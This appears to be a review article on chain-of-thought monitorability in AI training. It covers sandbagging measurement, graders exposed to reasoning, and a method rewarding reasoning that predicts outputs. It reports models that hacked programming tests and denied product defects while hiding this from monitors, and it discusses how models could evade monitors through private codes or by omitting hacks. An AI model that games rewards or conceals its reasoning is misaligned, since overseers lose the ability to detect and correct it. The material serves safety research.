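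Measurement noise can also be misleading. To test whether a monitor notices sandbagging, Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with an intervention meant to cause it and 30 times without. They used to keep every problem where sandbagging appeared to increase. But an intervention that has no real effect on a problem will still appear to increase sandbagging about half the time.

Late in one frontier run, the monitorability score seemed to drop. The team concluded that the model was rarely sandbagging by then, so the monitor had little to find. A lab could mistake this better behaviour for concealment, so the team now uses 18 of the 30 samples to decide whether a problem counts and the other 12 to calculate the score.

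The evidence so far supports fixing exploitable tasks first, because this removes the reward for both open and hidden hacks. If a task cannot be fixed, penalizing the output puts less direct pressure on the model's reasoning than using a grader that reads the reasoning. Adding a probe to training may be worthwhile if the model can earn the reward through honest work and the lab keeps a different kind of check out of training. The case for training against chain-of-thought monitors is the weakest, because a model can often satisfy them by leaving something out of its reasoning, and the lab then loses a source of evidence about everything else the model does.

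### Checking what graders receive

Hiding a model's reasoning from graders works only if the lab knows what its graders receive. In an appendix it calls wild speculation, Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic's errors happened because many groups built training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all. The simplest check it proposes is to read 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward code.

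If a share e of attempts exposes the reasoning, the chance that m randomly chosen attempts include at least one that exposes it is 1 − (1 − e)ᵐ. The table applies this formula to four of the exposure rates from the accidents, assuming that the reader recognises an exposed chain of thought on sight.

| Exposed share | Where it occurred | Chance of finding it in 100 examples | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
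|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.27% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | About 1,100 |
| 0.01% | Earlier Opus 4.6 error, at most | 1% | About 30,000 |

A few hours of reading would therefore almost certainly have caught the largest error, as Redwood Research also concludes, but not the smallest. Sampling each training environment separately would help with rare errors, since a single example would reveal an environment that always exposes the reasoning. Redwood Research also suggests focusing on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. It estimates that building a process to catch most faulty environments before use would take a couple of person-weeks.

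Software can search much more text than a person can read, as OpenAI's scan of its earlier runs showed. Such a scan can show that a grader received the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning affected the grade.

To test whether a grader responds to a model's reasoning, Redwood Research proposes changing only the reasoning in a saved attempt and recalculating the reward. For example, a developer could add a sentence in which the model admits to cheating. If the reward falls, the grader is responding to the reasoning. The result can depend on the change, because a grader that doesn't respond to a reworded calculation might still lower the reward for an admission.

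Language models used as graders can give different scores to the same text, so detecting a small effect takes many comparisons. Suppose repeated scores for the same attempt have a standard deviation of 0.1, and exposure lowers the average score by 0.01. A developer would need about 1,600 pairs of scores for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company that trains on hundreds of millions of attempts could easily collect that many.

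Neither check would detect spillover. If a grader reads only the output, changing the reasoning afterwards can't change the reward, even though training on that reward would influence the model's reasoning. The checks also miss any pressure from filtering training data or from choosing which tasks to repair.

Outsiders have had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. The team will test, among other claims, that training did not incentivize subversion. Apollo will have access to relevant training data and records of interventions in training, and will publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings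 simply because they are unfavourable.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Zvi objects that these arrangements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. For this question, the most important access assessors could have is to the exact text that graders received.

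### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

All of these practices try to limit damage to the chain of thought. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar and colleagues instead try to improve it. They reward reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels for good and bad behaviour. They note that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) rewarded monitor accuracy directly, with limited and inconsistent gains.

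Their measure is again mutual information. Suppose a model writes an honest solution to one coding problem half the time and a hack the other half. Someone who knows only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about the result, the same as for a fair coin flip. Mutual information is the average amount of that uncertainty that reading the reasoning removes. The table assumes that the reasoning is equally reliable for hacks and honest solutions.

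| How often the reasoning points to the right outcome | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

In general, for a prompt X, reasoning Z and output O,

I(O; Z | X) = E[log p(O | X, Z) − log p(O | X)]

where E is the average over the model's attempts. To estimate this during training, Anwar and colleagues sample n attempts at a prompt and calculate how likely each output would be after each of the n chains of thought. Attempt i then earns

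rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are two attempts, and a one-token output has a probability of 90% after its own reasoning and 10% after the other attempt's reasoning. The average is 50%, so the reward is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If the output is equally likely after both, the reward is zero. A model that writes the same innocent reasoning before hacks and honest solutions therefore earns little.

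The full objective has two further parts:

maximise R(θ) subject to D(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε

R(θ) summarises the rewards, giving more weight to the least informative reasoning. In practice, the researchers cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile, so the model gains nothing by making its clearest reasoning clearer. D measures how much the trained model's outputs differ from the starting model's when both continue from the same reasoning. Without a limit on D, the model could invent a private code, such as opening with one harmless word before a hack and another before an honest solution.

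D is a χ² divergence. With two outcomes, it equals d²/q + d²/(1 − q), where q is the starting probability of a hack after a given chain of thought and d is the change in that probability. A limit of ε = 0.4 would allow the probability to rise from 10% to about 29%. The limit applies only to what follows a given chain of thought, so the model can still change its behaviour by reasoning differently.

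### Results on three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative because of earlier training. One was GPT-OSS-120B, which had been trained to shorten its reasoning on science questions. GPT-5.6-Luna scored each chain of thought for completeness and legibility. The method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on a related set of science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered only 42% on a broad test of knowledge and 24% on competition mathematics.

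Scores on the science questions had originally fallen modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Another table in the paper lists the recovered model at 3.465, slightly below the 3.48 for the shortened model before recovery. The figures may come from different rounds of scoring, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the percentages with caution.

The other two models had learned to conceal misbehaviour. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had trained on programming exercises against a reasoning monitor. The second was the copy of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to deny product defects by training on documents about monitoring. The last column of the table multiplies the rate of misbehaviour by the share that the monitor missed.

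| Model | Misbehaviour | Share the monitor caught | Undetected misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, before recovery | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Programming, after recovery | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Product defects, before recovery | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Product defects, after recovery | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

The programming model also solved more exercises properly, 48.6% compared with 11.2%, although the new reward did not depend on passing tests. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues took reasoning from the recovered models and had the old model write code from it. The old model solved 47.6% of the exercises, almost as many as when the recovered models wrote the code. The training had apparently done more to bring back reasoning that leads to honest solutions than to teach the model to confess to hacks. The monitor still missed over 60% of the remaining hacks.

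Removing the limit on drift had opposite effects on the two models. The model that hid defects became completely honest in this test, probably because the limit had kept it close to a dishonest starting point. The programming model solved only 20.7% of its exercises, and the monitor wrongly flagged 20% of its other solutions, up from 3.9% with the limit.

The product-defect results support the abstract's claim that the method recovers most or all of the lost monitorability. The mathematics results do not, and the monitor's 37% detection rate on programming hacks gives the claim little support. The researchers also chose ε for the programming model by comparing detection and false-alarm rates during training. Calculating those rates requires knowing which solutions are hacks, so a developer facing an unknown hack could not tune the method this way.

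The method also had some benefits for undamaged models. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and had monitors predict from part of its reasoning whether the response would be safe. Accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 60.5% to 70.2% for one small monitor and from 71.4% to 80.2% for a probe.

### Pressure towards disclosure

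The method puts optimization pressure on the chain of thought, so a strong version of it would conflict with a literal reading of OpenAI's stated aim. But the pressure differs from that of a penalty for suspicious reasoning, which rewards a model for leaving a hack out of its chain of thought. This method rewards reasoning that shows whether a hack or an honest answer will follow. The model also gets no feedback about what a particular monitor misses.

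The model could still earn the reward in unhelpful ways, most easily by writing the answer in its reasoning before giving it as the output. In many of the published samples, the recovered product-defect model ends its reasoning with the final answer, though the original model often did much the same. Such reasoning can help a monitor stop a harmful action, but it doesn't show why the model chose that action. In the medical cases studied by Bürger and colleagues, a chain of thought that named the diagnosis would predict the output almost perfectly and still omit the influence of the patient's sex.

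The method also depends on the model's behavior varying across attempts at the same prompt. If the model always hacks on a certain prompt, mentioning the hack doesn't make its behavior any easier to predict. The reward would then go to reasoning that predicts incidental details, such as how the model will arrange its code. The programming model hacked often, but its occasional honest solutions provided some of the variation the training needed.

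The training objective also doesn't reward legibility, because the model itself calculates how informative its reasoning is. Text that only the model can interpret receives as much reward as plain English. The limit on drift discourages the model from inventing a new code, but a code it already has would still be rewarded. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to selectively conceal its reasoning.

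They checked for one warning sign, whether the recovery training gave the shortened GPT-OSS-120B more control over its reasoning, and found little change. On CoT-Control, after a correction for length, the model followed 6.1% of instructions about its reasoning before that training and between 6.0% and 7.0% afterwards. The earlier training that shortened its reasoning had already roughly doubled the score, from 3.2%. A developer who shortens a model's reasoning to save money may therefore make that reasoning easier for the model to control, as well as less complete.

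Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would survive further training or pressure to evade a monitor, and whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. They also failed to reproduce the product-defect result on two other models, so it comes from GPT-OSS-120B alone. A useful next experiment would be to train one of two identical models this way, put both through ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks with a hidden flaw, and compare, on tests neither has seen, how often each hacks without the monitor detecting it.
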